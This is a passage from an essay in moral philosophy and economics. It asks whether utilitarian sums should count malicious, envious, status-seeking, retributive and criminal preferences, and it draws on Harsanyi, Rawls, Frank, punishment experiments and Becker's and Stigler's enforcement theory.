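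A utilitarian could base desert on character instead of wrongdoing. If vice is ill will toward others, he can identify it without first deciding which acts are wrong. Kagan's account allows this, since he treats virtue and vice as placeholders for whatever the true basis of desert turns out to be. But the utilitarian then has to combine everything about a person into one figure. A reviewer of *The Geometry of Desert* objects that a man who is sometimes very cruel and sometimes unusually generous may get the same figure as a man who is never especially cruel or generous. Ross avoided the circularity of defining desert by wrongdoing because he thought we know directly that we have a duty not to injure others, but he wasn't a utilitarian.

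Adjusting for the object also requires a prior judgement about which things deserve to be enjoyed. Feldman discusses a man who spends all his time on obscene pleasures in a pigsty. Many people would deny that his life is good, but discounting his pleasures raises the same difficulty as discounting those of the man who counts blades of grass. The utilitarian could avoid this difficulty by discounting only pleasures taken in other people's suffering or misfortune.

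Even then, a reduced factor, like any fixed discount, would not solve the problem of the sadistic majority. Adjusting for each person's record may not help at all, since the sadists could have spotless records and the victim a bad one. Cooley's *Readjusting Utility for Justice* (2000) similarly argues that Feldman's theory may escape the exact counterexamples that trouble other utilitarians but remains open to versions of them.

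Defenders can answer by setting the factor for pleasure in a victim's suffering at zero or below. A factor of zero is Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, which doesn't require a theory of desert. At −0.5, the 15 units that 150 sadists gain count as −7.5, and the victim's loss of 10 brings the total to −17.5. The same factor would make the universe of Smart's deluded sadist worse than an empty one. Someone who wanted to protect victims would have no reason to judge it worse, because that universe has no victims.

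## Should envy and the wish for status be excluded too?

Harsanyi grouped envy with sadism, and few philosophers have defended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who defend the rationality of emotions usually make an exception for envy and a few other nasty ones. But *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2020) quotes another passage from 1977, in which Harsanyi's examples of antisocial attitudes are sadism, resentment and malice. These were only examples, so the omission of envy may mean nothing. But people use "envy" for several different attitudes, and his argument from goodwill doesn't count against all of them.

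### What an envious person wants

Suppose Nora wins a promotion that Owen also wanted. Owen might want her to lose the job even if he still wouldn't get it. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) calls this "envy proper" and defines it as hostility towards other people's greater good even though their good fortune takes nothing away from us. An envious person in this sense would give up something of his own to bring the other person down, so acting on envy can leave both worse off.

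Owen might instead feel what Rawls calls emulative envy and work harder in the hope of getting a similar post. He might feel a pang whenever he passes Nora's office and want nothing done about it. He might resent the decision because he believes the manager broke the rules. Or he might want the job because its holder gets first choice of projects, and only one person can choose first.

Someone who wishes both Owen and Nora well can't share Owen's hope that Nora loses her job when nothing would be gained by it. They can hope that Owen gets a similar post, that his pang of envy passes and that the company corrects an unfair decision. So Harsanyi's argument supports ignoring Owen's hostility but not his ambition or his pain. It doesn't support ignoring a justified grievance either, though the best reason to reopen a rigged promotion is the rigging itself rather than Owen's distress.

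In practice it is hard to remove the hostility and leave the rest. Suppose Owen loses half a unit of utility for every unit by which Nora's self-regarding welfare exceeds his:

$$U_O = w_O - 0.5\,(w_N - w_O) = 1.5\,w_O - 0.5\,w_N$$

If a utilitarian removes only the negative term, every unit of welfare Owen gains counts one and a half times. A benefit worth 10 units to him would then count as 15 and outweigh one worth 12 to a colleague who envies nobody. To avoid giving Owen extra weight because he is envious, the utilitarian has to remove everything that depends on the gap, including Owen's pain at being behind.

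### Rawls on excusable envy

Rawls gives a reason not to ignore that pain. He asks which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He assumes that the choosers feel no envy, because he thinks the choice shouldn't depend on which psychological traits happen to be common. But he then checks whether a society based on the chosen principles would arouse so much envy that it became unworkable. One of these principles, the difference principle, allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off, including, in theory, very large inequalities in return for small benefits.

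Rawls regards most envy as a vice that we should try to get rid of. But he calls envy excusable when the gap between people is so large that it damages a person's self-respect, and nobody could reasonably expect that person to feel otherwise. He grants that satisfying this envy would make the person better off. He also thinks self-respect is the most important of the goods that a society's institutions affect, so the people choosing principles of justice would not agree to treat its loss as irrelevant.

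This is an argument for counting the injury, which we can do without counting the wish to bring others down. Rawls thinks that envy turns hostile when people doubt their own worth, when everyday life keeps reminding them painfully of their position, and when they see no constructive way to improve it. A government can change all of these conditions without making anyone poorer. Suppose a factory's separate entrance for workers humiliates forty people, each of whom loses half a unit. Opening the main entrance to everyone would prevent this total loss of 20 units and cause a loss of 5. That would be a clear improvement, but a utilitarian who gave envious pain no weight might count only the loss of 5. The rule that ranked Edgar's options correctly works here too, because it counts distress but not relief that comes only from someone else's loss.

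Rawls expected little excusable envy in a just society, because its citizens would have equal rights and would mostly compare themselves with others in their own associations. In *Warding off the Evil Eye*, Pearson (2023) considers such separate groups highly unrealistic. He also thinks Rawls underestimates envy between rivals for the same office or contract, which a competitive society is likely to increase.

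Other critics whom Pearson discusses want envy to have a larger role in theories of justice. Patrick Tomlin argues that envy cannot be eliminated, so people choosing principles of justice should take it into account from the start. Joshua Green thinks a just society should encourage some envy, because it motivates the worst-off to stop the richest from becoming too dominant. A utilitarian could accept Green's point without counting envious wishes, because if envy helps to keep a society free, the sum already includes its good effects on everyone's welfare.

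### Eleven neighbours and a rich man

Suppose a fire lowers a rich man's welfare by 10 units and benefits nobody materially. Eleven neighbours have always envied him, and each is 1 unit happier now that he has less. If their envy counts in full, the fire raises the total by 1, which gives a utilitarian a reason not to call the fire brigade. If it doesn't count, the fire lowers the total by 10. If it counts at a fraction *d* of full weight, the fire changes the total by 11*d* − 10, so it is an improvement only if *d* is above ten elevenths.

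Some of these neighbours' envy may have been excusable, so the fire may have relieved a real injury. Under the rule that ignores relief through another's loss, this still doesn't count in favour of letting the house burn. But a harmless remedy that relieved them just as well would be worth up to 11 units.

*Justifications for Redistribution* (2018) describes envy as a negative spillover and discusses whether it justifies redistribution. A utilitarian who excluded envy would say that it doesn't, but could still support taxing the rich man because money usually does more good for people who have less of it. If a tax made him 10 units worse off and paid for food and heating that made each of his eleven neighbours 1 unit better off, it would raise the total by 1 even if nobody envied him.

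This matters because some conservative writers have attributed the demand for equality to envy. Rawls answers that they would first have to show that the equality in question is unjust and bound to make everyone worse off, including the poor. The fire does make everyone worse off, at least in material terms, but the tax doesn't.

### A race that nobody wins

People who want status may harm each other without wishing each other harm. Suppose Helen and Ian can each pay 3 units for a grander car. If only one of them buys one, the buyer gains 5 units of status and the other loses 5. If both or neither buy one, their status doesn't change.

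| Who pays | Helen | Ian | Total with status | Total without status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Helen | 2 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| Both | −3 | −3 | −6 | −6 |

Each does better by paying, whatever the other does. If Ian doesn't pay, Helen gains 2 by paying. If he does, she loses 3 by paying and 5 by not paying. So both pay, neither gets ahead, and together they waste 6 units. A ban on grand cars would save those 6 units whether or not status counted in the sum, because the leader's gain in status always equals the other's loss.

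This equality disappears if they care about status to different degrees. Suppose that status is still worth 5 to Helen but only 1 to Ian. Helen then buys the car and Ian doesn't. If status counts, she gains 2 and he loses 1, so the total rises by 1 and a utilitarian would let her have it. If status doesn't count, the car lowers the total by 3.

### Goods whose worth depends on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976 for goods such as Helen's car. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank 2008) defines them as goods whose usefulness depends strongly on how they compare with others of the same kind. Frank's example is a suit for a job interview. If some applicants start wearing expensive tailored suits, the others become less likely to impress the interviewer, and they can regret this without envying anyone.

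The economist Robert Frank argues that people compete harder over some goods than others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation when others have six than two weeks when others have one. Frank concludes that people care more about relative position in housing than in vacations, and therefore work too much to buy houses that are too big.

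These two answers don't by themselves show that people care more about position in housing than in vacation time. Suppose the value of a good to someone is the amount she has minus γ times the amount others have. She will choose the smaller house if γ is above 0.25 and the longer vacation if γ is below 0.4. Someone with a γ of 0.3 for both goods would therefore give both popular answers, even though she cares equally about position in each.

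Sara Solnick and David Hemenway carried out the best-known survey of this kind, *Is More Always Better?* (1998), with 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Relative position mattered most to respondents for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for vacation time, which supports Frank's contrast.

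By the same formula, anyone who chose $50,000 had a γ above about 0.29. But γ isn't a measure of envy, since someone might choose the lower income because she enjoys being ahead, would feel humiliated by being behind, or expects the richest families to get the best homes and schools. The question can't separate the wish to rise from the wish that others fall, because the person's rank and everyone else's income change together.

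A better test of hostility would hold the person's own income and rank fixed. Someone who earns $50,000 could choose whether people who earn more get $100,000 or $200,000. If she prefers $100,000, she dislikes the gap or wishes them ill. She could then choose whether people who earn less get $25,000 or $10,000. If she prefers $10,000, pain at being behind can't explain it, although a love of being far ahead might. But she wouldn't give up any money in either choice. The money-burning experiments are closer to Rawls's definition, because some players gave up their own money to make others lose.

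### Frank's case for a tax

When one person's choice harms others, economists usually treat the harm as a reason for a tax. Frank applies this reasoning to competitive spending. He argues that an income tax, which on the standard view discourages useful work, also discourages people from working longer just to get ahead of one another. He has also proposed a progressive consumption tax, which the Cato Institute, in a critical article, describes as taxing people who consume more at higher rates.

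Frank's evidence suggests that this kind of competition affects more than a few luxuries. The median new house in the United States grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that standard theories predict. He thinks that when the rich build larger houses, the people just below them come to expect larger ones too, and so on down the scale. American counties with more unequal earnings also have higher house prices, longer commutes and more bankruptcies and divorces. These are correlations, and unequal counties may differ in other ways. But Frank also cites a study in which people with richer neighbours were less happy, and differences in who chose to live where did not seem to fully explain this.

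He suspects that many economists ignore such preferences for the same reason they would ignore a sadist's. He agrees that we should teach children not to envy others. But he thinks these spending races have less to do with envy than with real rewards, since a family that doesn't keep up with local spending on housing may have to send its children to worse schools. He says that taxing the spending doesn't endorse envy any more than charging a factory for its waste endorses pollution.

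The comparison is only partly right. A waste fee doesn't endorse pollution, but it does favour the people downstream, because their losses determine how high it should be. If a mansion's neighbours lose a place at a good school, a tax can reflect this loss without counting anybody's envy, but if they lose only their peace of mind, the size of the tax depends on their envy. A critic writing for the Mises Institute similarly accepts that comparing houses isn't envy, but thinks that demanding to bring richer people down to one's own level is, and that envy is a poor basis for policy.

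### Two governments and one tax

A government that gave status no weight might still impose Frank's tax. Suppose that a pound of consumption is worth 1 unit to everyone, and that each person also gains *s* units of status for every pound by which he consumes more than the average. Someone below the average loses status at the same rate. Across the whole population the gains and losses add up to zero, so the total is the same with status or without it. But in a large population each worker treats an extra pound as worth 1 + *s*, although it adds only 1 to the total. A tax rate *t* on earnings corrects this if

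$$(1-t)(1+s) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If *s* is 0.25, the tax rate is 20%. A government would impose this tax whether or not it respects the wish for status. Its reason would be that each person who gets ahead lowers the status of others or, if it doesn't respect the wish, that people are giving up leisure for something that doesn't count.

Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, reach a similar result in a much more general model of income tax. They call the first kind of government welfarist and the second paternalist. The two governments' rules for marginal tax rates (the rates on an extra pound of income) are often very similar and sometimes identical. In the paper's simulations, average tax rates and overall redistribution are often similar too.

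In the 2017 version of their paper, the rules are identical if everyone compares himself with the average and cares equally about status, and the government can tax people according to their ability. The filter can matter once some people care more about status than others, as with Helen and Ian. In the 2014 version, the rules also match if people compare themselves only with others of their own type, but some differences remain when the government faces further constraints, as real governments do.

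The two governments can disagree sharply when people compare themselves with foreigners. In the 2020 paper that quotes Harsanyi, Aronsson and colleagues show that one government may conclude that its citizens save too much while the other concludes that they save too little. Gains and losses in status no longer cancel out within a country, because all its citizens can move ahead of people abroad. A government that respects the wish for status counts this as a gain and ignores the foreigners' loss.

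Countries can then get into the same race as Helen and Ian. If each could pay 3 units for a lead worth 5, two governments that counted their citizens' status would both pay, and neither would gain a lead. If both ignored status, they would keep their money, and their citizens would be better off even by their own full preferences. In the model, paternalist governments that act separately reach the best outcome for the world, while welfarist ones usually don't unless they cooperate.

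Status seeking needn't be wasteful. If Helen and Ian competed by each giving 3 units to a hospital, and the hospital used them to provide treatment worth 3 units, a ban would save nothing. Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner (2024), in *Charity, Status, and Optimal Taxation*, compare a government that values the "warm glow" people get from giving with one that doesn't. If giving has no transaction costs, both governments should subsidize it so heavily that private gifts replace all government spending on the public good. The 2021 version also finds that the main qualitative results still hold if the government follows Harsanyi further and ignores people's wish to consume more than others.

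A dislike of inequality is a harder case than the wish for status. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023), in *Optimal Taxation and Other-Regarding Preferences*, find that it can substantially raise optimal marginal tax rates, including those on the highest incomes. Some people in their models dislike gaps between their own income and other people's, which may look like envy when they earn less. Others want incomes to be more equal, whatever their own position. One person's work hardly changes the national distribution of income, so this impartial wish gives nobody a reason to work too much. A government that ignored the wish would therefore have no overwork of this kind to correct. Counting the wish can thus make a large difference to the tax, as it did in the example of the rich man's fire.

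## Is the wish to see wrongdoers punished malicious?

Leo killed Ruth's son during a robbery, and Ruth wants him to spend twenty years in prison. She would want this even if the sentence deterred nobody and Leo were certain never to hurt anyone again. She wants his suffering for its own sake, so her wish seems malicious.

Some writers classify it as malicious. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists vengefulness and retributivism as forms of spite, and distinguishes them from punishment for a practical purpose such as deterrence. Harsanyi counts resentment among the antisocial attitudes, and his argument from goodwill appears to cover Ruth too. Someone who wishes both her and Leo well can hope that she finds peace, but can't want his suffering for its own sake. But most people would hesitate to treat Ruth's wish like Carl's wish that Dora be ruined.

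### Four marks

A retributive wish might differ from malice in four ways. It depends on guilt, so Ruth would drop it if Leo turned out to be innocent. It is proportionate, so she wants twenty years rather than endless torture. It ends once Leo has served his sentence. And it also applies to the person who holds it, so Ruth would accept that she deserved the same if she had killed somebody's son.

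A single coefficient of concern can't represent a wish like this. Suppose Leo suffers an amount *s*, and Ruth thinks he deserves *s*\*. The part of her utility that depends on his punishment is then

$$R(s) = -k\,|s - s^*|$$

where *k* is how much she cares. Until Leo has suffered as much as she thinks he deserves, each further unit of suffering raises her utility by *k*, exactly as it would for a malicious person with a coefficient of −*k*. Beyond that point it lowers her utility. If she learns that he is innocent, *s*\* is zero and she objects to any suffering at all. A malicious person's utility has no such turning point.

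The marks give these results for four cases.

| Mark | Grieving parent | Mob that has the right man | Mob that has the wrong man | Viewer who enjoys executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on guilt | Yes | Only if proof of innocence would stop it | Only if proof of innocence would stop it | Possibly |
| Proportionate | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | Not if he prefers slow deaths |
| Ceases after punishment | Often not | Hard to tell, as the man is dead | Hard to tell, as the man is dead | No, he waits for the next one |
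| Applies to oneself | Uncertain | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The two mobs may want the same thing. If both would release a man once they learned he was innocent, both wishes depend on guilt, and one mob is mistaken about whether its man is guilty. A utilitarian who counts only informed preferences would ignore the mistaken mob's wish without asking whether it was malicious. But if the mob with the guilty man would have hanged him even if it had known he was innocent, because of his race or because a crowd had already gathered, his guilt doesn't make its wish retributive.

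The viewer is harder to classify, because he might lose interest if he learned that the condemned man was innocent, and he might favour execution only for murder. But his attitude to the crimes shows that he is not purely retributive. Ruth would gladly give up any satisfaction from Leo's punishment to have her son back, while the viewer would lose his entertainment if nobody committed murder. In the formula, *R* is zero when there has been no crime and no punishment, and it is never higher than that. A purely retributive person therefore never gains from a crime and its punishment together, but the viewer does.

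Passing all four tests doesn't make a wish reasonable. Someone who believes that heretics deserve to burn may want to burn only heretics, and may sincerely accept the same fate if he ever loses his faith. Requiring punishment to be proportionate also excludes little if people can believe that an offender deserves any punishment, however severe. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment.

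### What people want when they punish

In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) tested whether ordinary people punish according to desert or deterrence. In their first experiment, 336 Princeton students read about a crime and recommended a punishment. In some versions, an embezzler wanted the money either for his gambling debts or for his company's underpaid factory workers overseas. The researchers also varied how hard the crime was to detect, because deterring a crime that people usually get away with requires a harsher penalty. The average punishment rose from 4.1 on a seven-point scale for the less blameworthy crimes to 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones, or from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. The deterrence factors did not affect the punishments students recommended.

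In the second experiment, 96 students sentenced the offender again after the researchers explained deterrence theory and asked them to apply it. They raised the average punishment from 3.8 to 4.8, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples, where people supported in the abstract laws based on deterrence but rejected their consequences.

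In several versions the worse crime was dumping toxic waste, which someone who cared only about deterrence would also be keener to prevent, so the embezzler's motives are a better test of desert. The results suggest that people who haven't been harmed want punishments roughly proportionate to the wrong. But in *Third-Party Punishment (2014)*, groups punished more when a penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive, so deterrence is sometimes more than a minor concern.

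People's motives look more mixed when they spend their own money to punish others. In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran games in 16 places. Players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. In some places, they punished the most generous contributors as much as the least generous. Paying to punish someone is therefore poor evidence that the punisher thinks that person did wrong.

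Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, studied people who had only witnessed a wrong. They told 315 students in Miami that they were playing with two other people, though a computer made the others' decisions. Everyone started with $5, and one player took either nothing or $4 from the student or from a stranger. The student could later give that player money or pay 25 cents for each dollar of the player's money they wanted to destroy. Of the 61 students who had lost $4, 13 destroyed at least $4 of the taker's money. Only 2 of the 65 who had seen a stranger lose $4 did so. These witnesses were hardly angrier than students who had seen nobody lose anything, and Pedersen and colleagues found that the witnesses mainly envied the taker's gains.

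That may have little bearing on how people react to a murder, but it suggests that some of what passes for disinterested justice is envy, and some is self-protection. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people infer from an offender's mistreatment of others how he would treat them, and punish accordingly. When they had direct information about how he would treat them, they relied on that instead. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* describes an experiment in which people punished an unfair player less if they imagined that he was their friend. A wish to punish strangers more harshly than friends for the same offence is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the wish apply to oneself.

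### Does punishment satisfy the wish?

A hedonist who wants to count Ruth's wish has to know how much pleasure punishment would bring her. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, had students play an investment game in which a computer-simulated player urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped contributing. Fourteen of the 15 students who had the chance to fine her did so, paying an average of 51 cents. Their mood averaged 3.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among students who had no such chance. Ten minutes later, they were also thinking about her more. Students who only imagined fining her expected a mood of 4.53.

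In a later experiment, the researchers let some students watch someone else impose the fine. These students were in a better mood (averaging 4.33) than those who imposed it themselves (3.74), but no better than students in a game without punishment (4.58). The groups were small and the players had lost only a few dollars. Even so, the experiments do not support the idea that wronged people enjoy seeing an offender punished.

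Studies of crime victims are only slightly more encouraging. In *Does perpetrator punishment satisfy victims' feelings of revenge?*, Orth (2004) found no relation between the severity of punishment and vengeful feelings among 174 victims. He also followed 31 victims from a few weeks before the trial until a few weeks after it. Among them, harsher punishment predicted a fall in vengeful feelings, but these feelings were mostly stable. Orth concluded that punishment satisfies them only partly and temporarily. Many grieving parents may therefore go on wishing the offender ill and so fail the test, though someone can still feel vengeful while accepting that the offender has been punished enough.

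Punishment seems to satisfy people through the message it sends the offender as much as through the loss it imposes. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011) examined whether, for revenge to satisfy, the avenger needs to see the offender suffer or the offender has to understand why. According to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, the evidence favours understanding. Avengers were most satisfied when the offender acknowledged that the punishment was for his earlier behaviour. Without that acknowledgement, they were no more satisfied than people whose offender had won a lottery. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) reports that Friederike Funk and other researchers found that punishment satisfied victims only if the offender's attitude changed.

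If Ruth mainly wants Leo to understand what he did, someone who wishes them both well can share that wish. It may even be possible to grant it without making him suffer more. McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, review 14 studies of crime victims. Four were trials that randomly assigned victims to ordinary criminal proceedings or to restorative justice conferences, which bring victims and offenders together. The conferences reduced victims' desire for violent revenge. But people want more than understanding. In the experiments In-Mind describes, the most satisfied people had both taken revenge and been understood.

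A preference utilitarian can't dismiss the wish just because satisfying it brings little pleasure. Almost every student who could fine the free rider chose to. Some might have changed their minds if they had known how they would feel, but In-Mind also reports experiments in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood. So people's informed preference may well be to punish even if it makes them feel worse.

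### Bentham's vindictive satisfaction

Bentham counted the pleasure that punishment gives to victims, and to anyone else whose ill will the crime has aroused, as a real benefit, which he called vindictive satisfaction. He thought that a punishment chosen for other reasons should take a form that provides this pleasure if it can do so without adding to the offender's pain. But he thought nobody should impose a punishment merely to provide it, because the pleasure never equals the offender's pain. *Bentham and Criminal Law* quotes his reminder that the offender is also a member of the community, and that the offender's interest matters as much as the victim's.

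Bentham would therefore let vindictive pleasure break a tie, as Carl's enjoyment might in the choice between two operating rooms. Bentham's claim that this pleasure never equals the pain of punishment resembles Hare's claim about Nazis, and it faces the same difficulty with crowds, since millions of people may want to see a notorious murderer suffer.

Bentham's restriction also needs more support than that claim gives it. Suppose Leo loses 1 unit for each year he spends in prison, and Ruth and the public together gain 0.8 units from each year up to the twenty they think he deserves. Each additional year of a sentence prevents less harm than the year before.

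| Sentence | Harm prevented | Total without the retributive wish | Total with the retributive wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 years | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| 20 years | 18 | −2 | 14 |

The satisfaction others get from Leo's punishment is always smaller than his pain, as Bentham says, yet counting it raises the best sentence from ten years to twenty. The last ten years cause Leo 10 units of pain, prevent 4 units of harm and give others 8 units of satisfaction. A utilitarian who counts this satisfaction like any other pleasure has no reason to provide it only when doing so requires no extra punishment.

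In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill traces the desire to punish to two natural impulses, self-defence and sympathy. An animal retaliates when something hurts it or its young. Human beings can sympathize with everyone and can see that a threat to society is a threat to themselves, so they come to resent injuries to people they have never met. Mill holds that the desire for vengeance "has nothing moral in it" until it is wholly subordinate to concern for the general good. He thinks a just person resents an injury to himself only if society also has an interest in preventing injuries of that kind.

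Mill's condition rules out private grudges, but it doesn't settle how much an offender should suffer. He suspected that most people secretly want an eye for an eye. He observed that some people measure a just punishment by the offender's guilt, and others by the minimum needed to prevent further crimes. He thought we could choose between these standards only by appeal to utility. Ruth's wish may therefore be moral in Mill's sense, but the argument for punishing Leo rests on everyone's need for security.

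Kaplow and Shavell count the wish itself. If people feel better knowing that vicious criminals get their just deserts, that feeling is part of their well-being, just as pleasure in art or wine is, and it counts for as much as it actually matters to them. On this view, the length of Leo's sentence should depend partly on how many people have heard of him. The weight is also hard to measure. *When Punishment Doesn't Pay* warns that people seem to treat punishing as a private good, so adding up their individual decisions may not reflect its social costs.

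### A taste or a judgement

Retributivists think all of this is irrelevant to whether punishment is justified. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that punishment is justified because wrongdoers deserve it, not because it satisfies onlookers. Kant, whom Carlsmith and colleagues quote, held that punishment must never be merely a means to some other good, and should be proportionate to the criminal's "internal wickedness". On the retributivist view, Leo would deserve the same punishment if a drug removed everyone's wish to see him punished, or if a million more people came to hate him.

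On this view, Ruth is making a moral judgement when she says that Leo should go to prison for twenty years. Her judgement may be right or wrong, but it makes little sense to add it to a sum as though it were a taste for wine. A government that already gave Leo what he deserved would count desert twice if it also counted the public's wish for him to get it.

If the wish to see wrongdoers punished is a judgement, we can ask whether it is correct. Kaplow and Shavell find little argument for retribution beyond metaphors such as restoring a moral balance. They add that even retributivists would leave most lies unpunished, and that asking what a convicted criminal deserves distracts from all those who are never caught. Retributivists can reply that liars deserve some punishment but that punishing them all would cost too much. They can also say that desert is a basic value, and that they can't give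 a further reason for it, just as utilitarians can't give a further reason why suffering is bad.

Leo gets twenty years if we count the wish in full, and ten if we count only the harm that punishment prevents. A strict retributivist ignores both totals and asks what he deserves, though Kaplow and Shavell note that most people who value fairness also give some weight to welfare. Someone who counts only prevention may still have to consider public opinion. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, describe Paul Robinson's theory that people obey the law more readily when its punishments match their own views of desert. If Robinson is right, a sentence the public found absurdly light could cause more crime.

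Leaving out retributive wishes altogether has a less obvious drawback, which is that it removes a reason not to punish the innocent. Suppose Leo is innocent but everyone believes he is guilty. Punishing him would deter other people just as well, and ten years in prison would still raise the total by 4 if the truth never came out. But Ruth and the public want the real murderer punished. If they knew the facts, each year of Leo's sentence would lower their combined utility by 0.8 units. Counting these informed preferences would bring the totals for five, ten and twenty years to −1, −4 and −18, so Leo would go free.

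Harsanyi's original filter, which removes only hostile preferences, can keep this protection. It would exclude the public's wish that a guilty man suffer, so a guilty Leo would get ten years. But it would count their informed wish that an innocent man go free and their objection to a punishment harsher than the offender deserved. Under his later rule, which excludes every preference about other people, these would not count either.

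## Do criminal and malicious gains count in cost-benefit analysis?

The totals for Leo's sentence left out anything he gained from the robbery. Economists who study how much to spend on preventing crime have disagreed since 1970 about whether such gains should count. Their usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money. Analysts normally value a gain at the most a person would pay for it, and a loss at the least they would accept as compensation. Cohen reports that US regulatory agencies have had to analyse their major rules this way since the early 1980s, and that the method later spread to criminal justice.

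A person has "standing" in an analysis if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. An analyst may count some of a person's gains and ignore others, as an input filter does.

### A stolen television

Suppose a burglar takes a television that is worth £500 to its owner and £200 to him. The social loss is £300 if his gain counts and £500 if it doesn't. A street-lighting scheme that costs £400 and prevents just this burglary is therefore worthwhile if the analyst leaves out his gain, but not if she counts it in full. If she counts it at a fraction *a* of its value, the loss in pounds is 500 − 200*a*, and the scheme is worthwhile when *a* is below one half.

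Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968, counted the gain in full. He treated crime like pollution, as one of many activities that harm outsiders, and defined the net damage from a number of offences *O* as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders:

$$D(O) = H(O) - G(O)$$

He then looked for the policy that minimizes this damage plus the cost of catching and punishing people. This approach implies that society should let some offences happen, because preventing them would cost more than the damage they do.

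Counting the gain makes less difference for professional theft than the television example suggests. Becker pointed out that thieves spend time and money on their work and risk prison. If people keep becoming burglars until burglary is barely worthwhile, these costs nearly equal the value of what they steal. If the burglar's costs are £180, he is only £20 better off, so the social loss is £480 and the lighting scheme passes even when his gain is counted. The dispute matters more for an opportunist who finds the back door open, because his costs are low.

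Whether a thief's gain counts matters most when he takes money. A television is usually worth less to a burglar than to its owner, but £500 in cash is worth the same to both. If the thief's gain counts, the only losses from stealing cash are the thief's costs and the fear and precautions that theft leads to. The same issue arises with tax evasion. Suppose an audit costs £300 and recovers £1,000 from an evader. If the evader's loss counts, it cancels the Treasury's gain, and the audit produces a net loss of £300 unless it also deters other people. If his loss is ignored, the audit produces a net benefit of £700.

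### Stigler's question

Stigler (1974) asked in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, what evidence there was that society values "the utility derived from a murder, rape, or arson". He allowed that a few crimes might benefit other people, as when an arsonist warms the neighbouring houses, but thought such gains too rare and small to affect policy.

He also suspected that Becker needed the gain for another purpose. A government can deter more people by raising a fine, and a higher fine costs almost nothing to impose. Unless something is lost when an offence is deterred, every fine should apparently be as high as possible. If offenders' gains count, those gains are what is lost. Stigler found a different reason for limiting punishment. If a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, so penalties for small crimes have to be light enough that larger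 crimes can be punished more heavily. Economists can therefore explain moderate punishments without counting offenders' gains.

This removes one reason for counting the gain but doesn't show that it should be left out. Stigler's evidence for leaving it out is that society has branded such utility illicit, but that is a fact about public opinion, and a utilitarian would want to know whether the public is right. The gains in his examples are also easier to exclude than a burglar's, because people who find a murderer's satisfaction worthless may still accept that a stolen television has some use for whoever watches it.

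### Pricing an act and forbidding it

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show what follows from counting gains. Suppose an act always does harm *h*, and everyone who commits it pays a fine *f*. The gain *g* varies from person to person, and *z*(*g*) describes how common each level of gain is. Only people who would gain more than the fine commit the act, so social welfare is

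$$W = \int_f^{\infty} (g - h)\, z(g)\, dg$$

If gains count, the best fine equals the harm, because people then commit the act only when they gain more than their victims lose. If gains don't count, *g* disappears from the bracket and every offence lowers welfare by *h*. The best fine is then high enough to stop everybody, if such a fine is possible. As Polinsky and Shavell say, a society that excluded the gains would want more deterrence, perhaps complete.

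That is a bad result for a starving hiker who breaks into an empty cabin and takes £50 worth of food. If his gain counts, a £50 fine compensates for the harm and he survives. If it doesn't, the analyst has no reason to stop raising the fine before it deters him and he dies outside. Cooter and Ulen, in *Law & Economics*, use the same case. They think most people agree that the hiker's benefit should count, and also that a rapist's pleasure shouldn't be weighed against his victim's pain. They find no such agreement about many other offences, even among economists. Some regulations exist to prevent harm, such as bans on dumping toxic chemicals in rivers. Others, such as limits on how much farmers may produce, protect favoured groups by making competition a crime. An analyst who ignored the gains from all illegal acts would treat a farmer who grew too much wheat like a firm that poisoned a river.

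Cooter and Ulen don't take sides, but they separate two aims a law can have. It can put a price on an act, so that people may do it if they pay for the harm, or it can try to stop the act altogether. They recommend trying to stop it when money can't fully compensate the victim, when people want their rights protected and not just their interests, or when offenders often escape. For example, a thief who steals a $1,000 television and has an even chance of being caught comes out $500 ahead on average if the only penalty is to pay for it.

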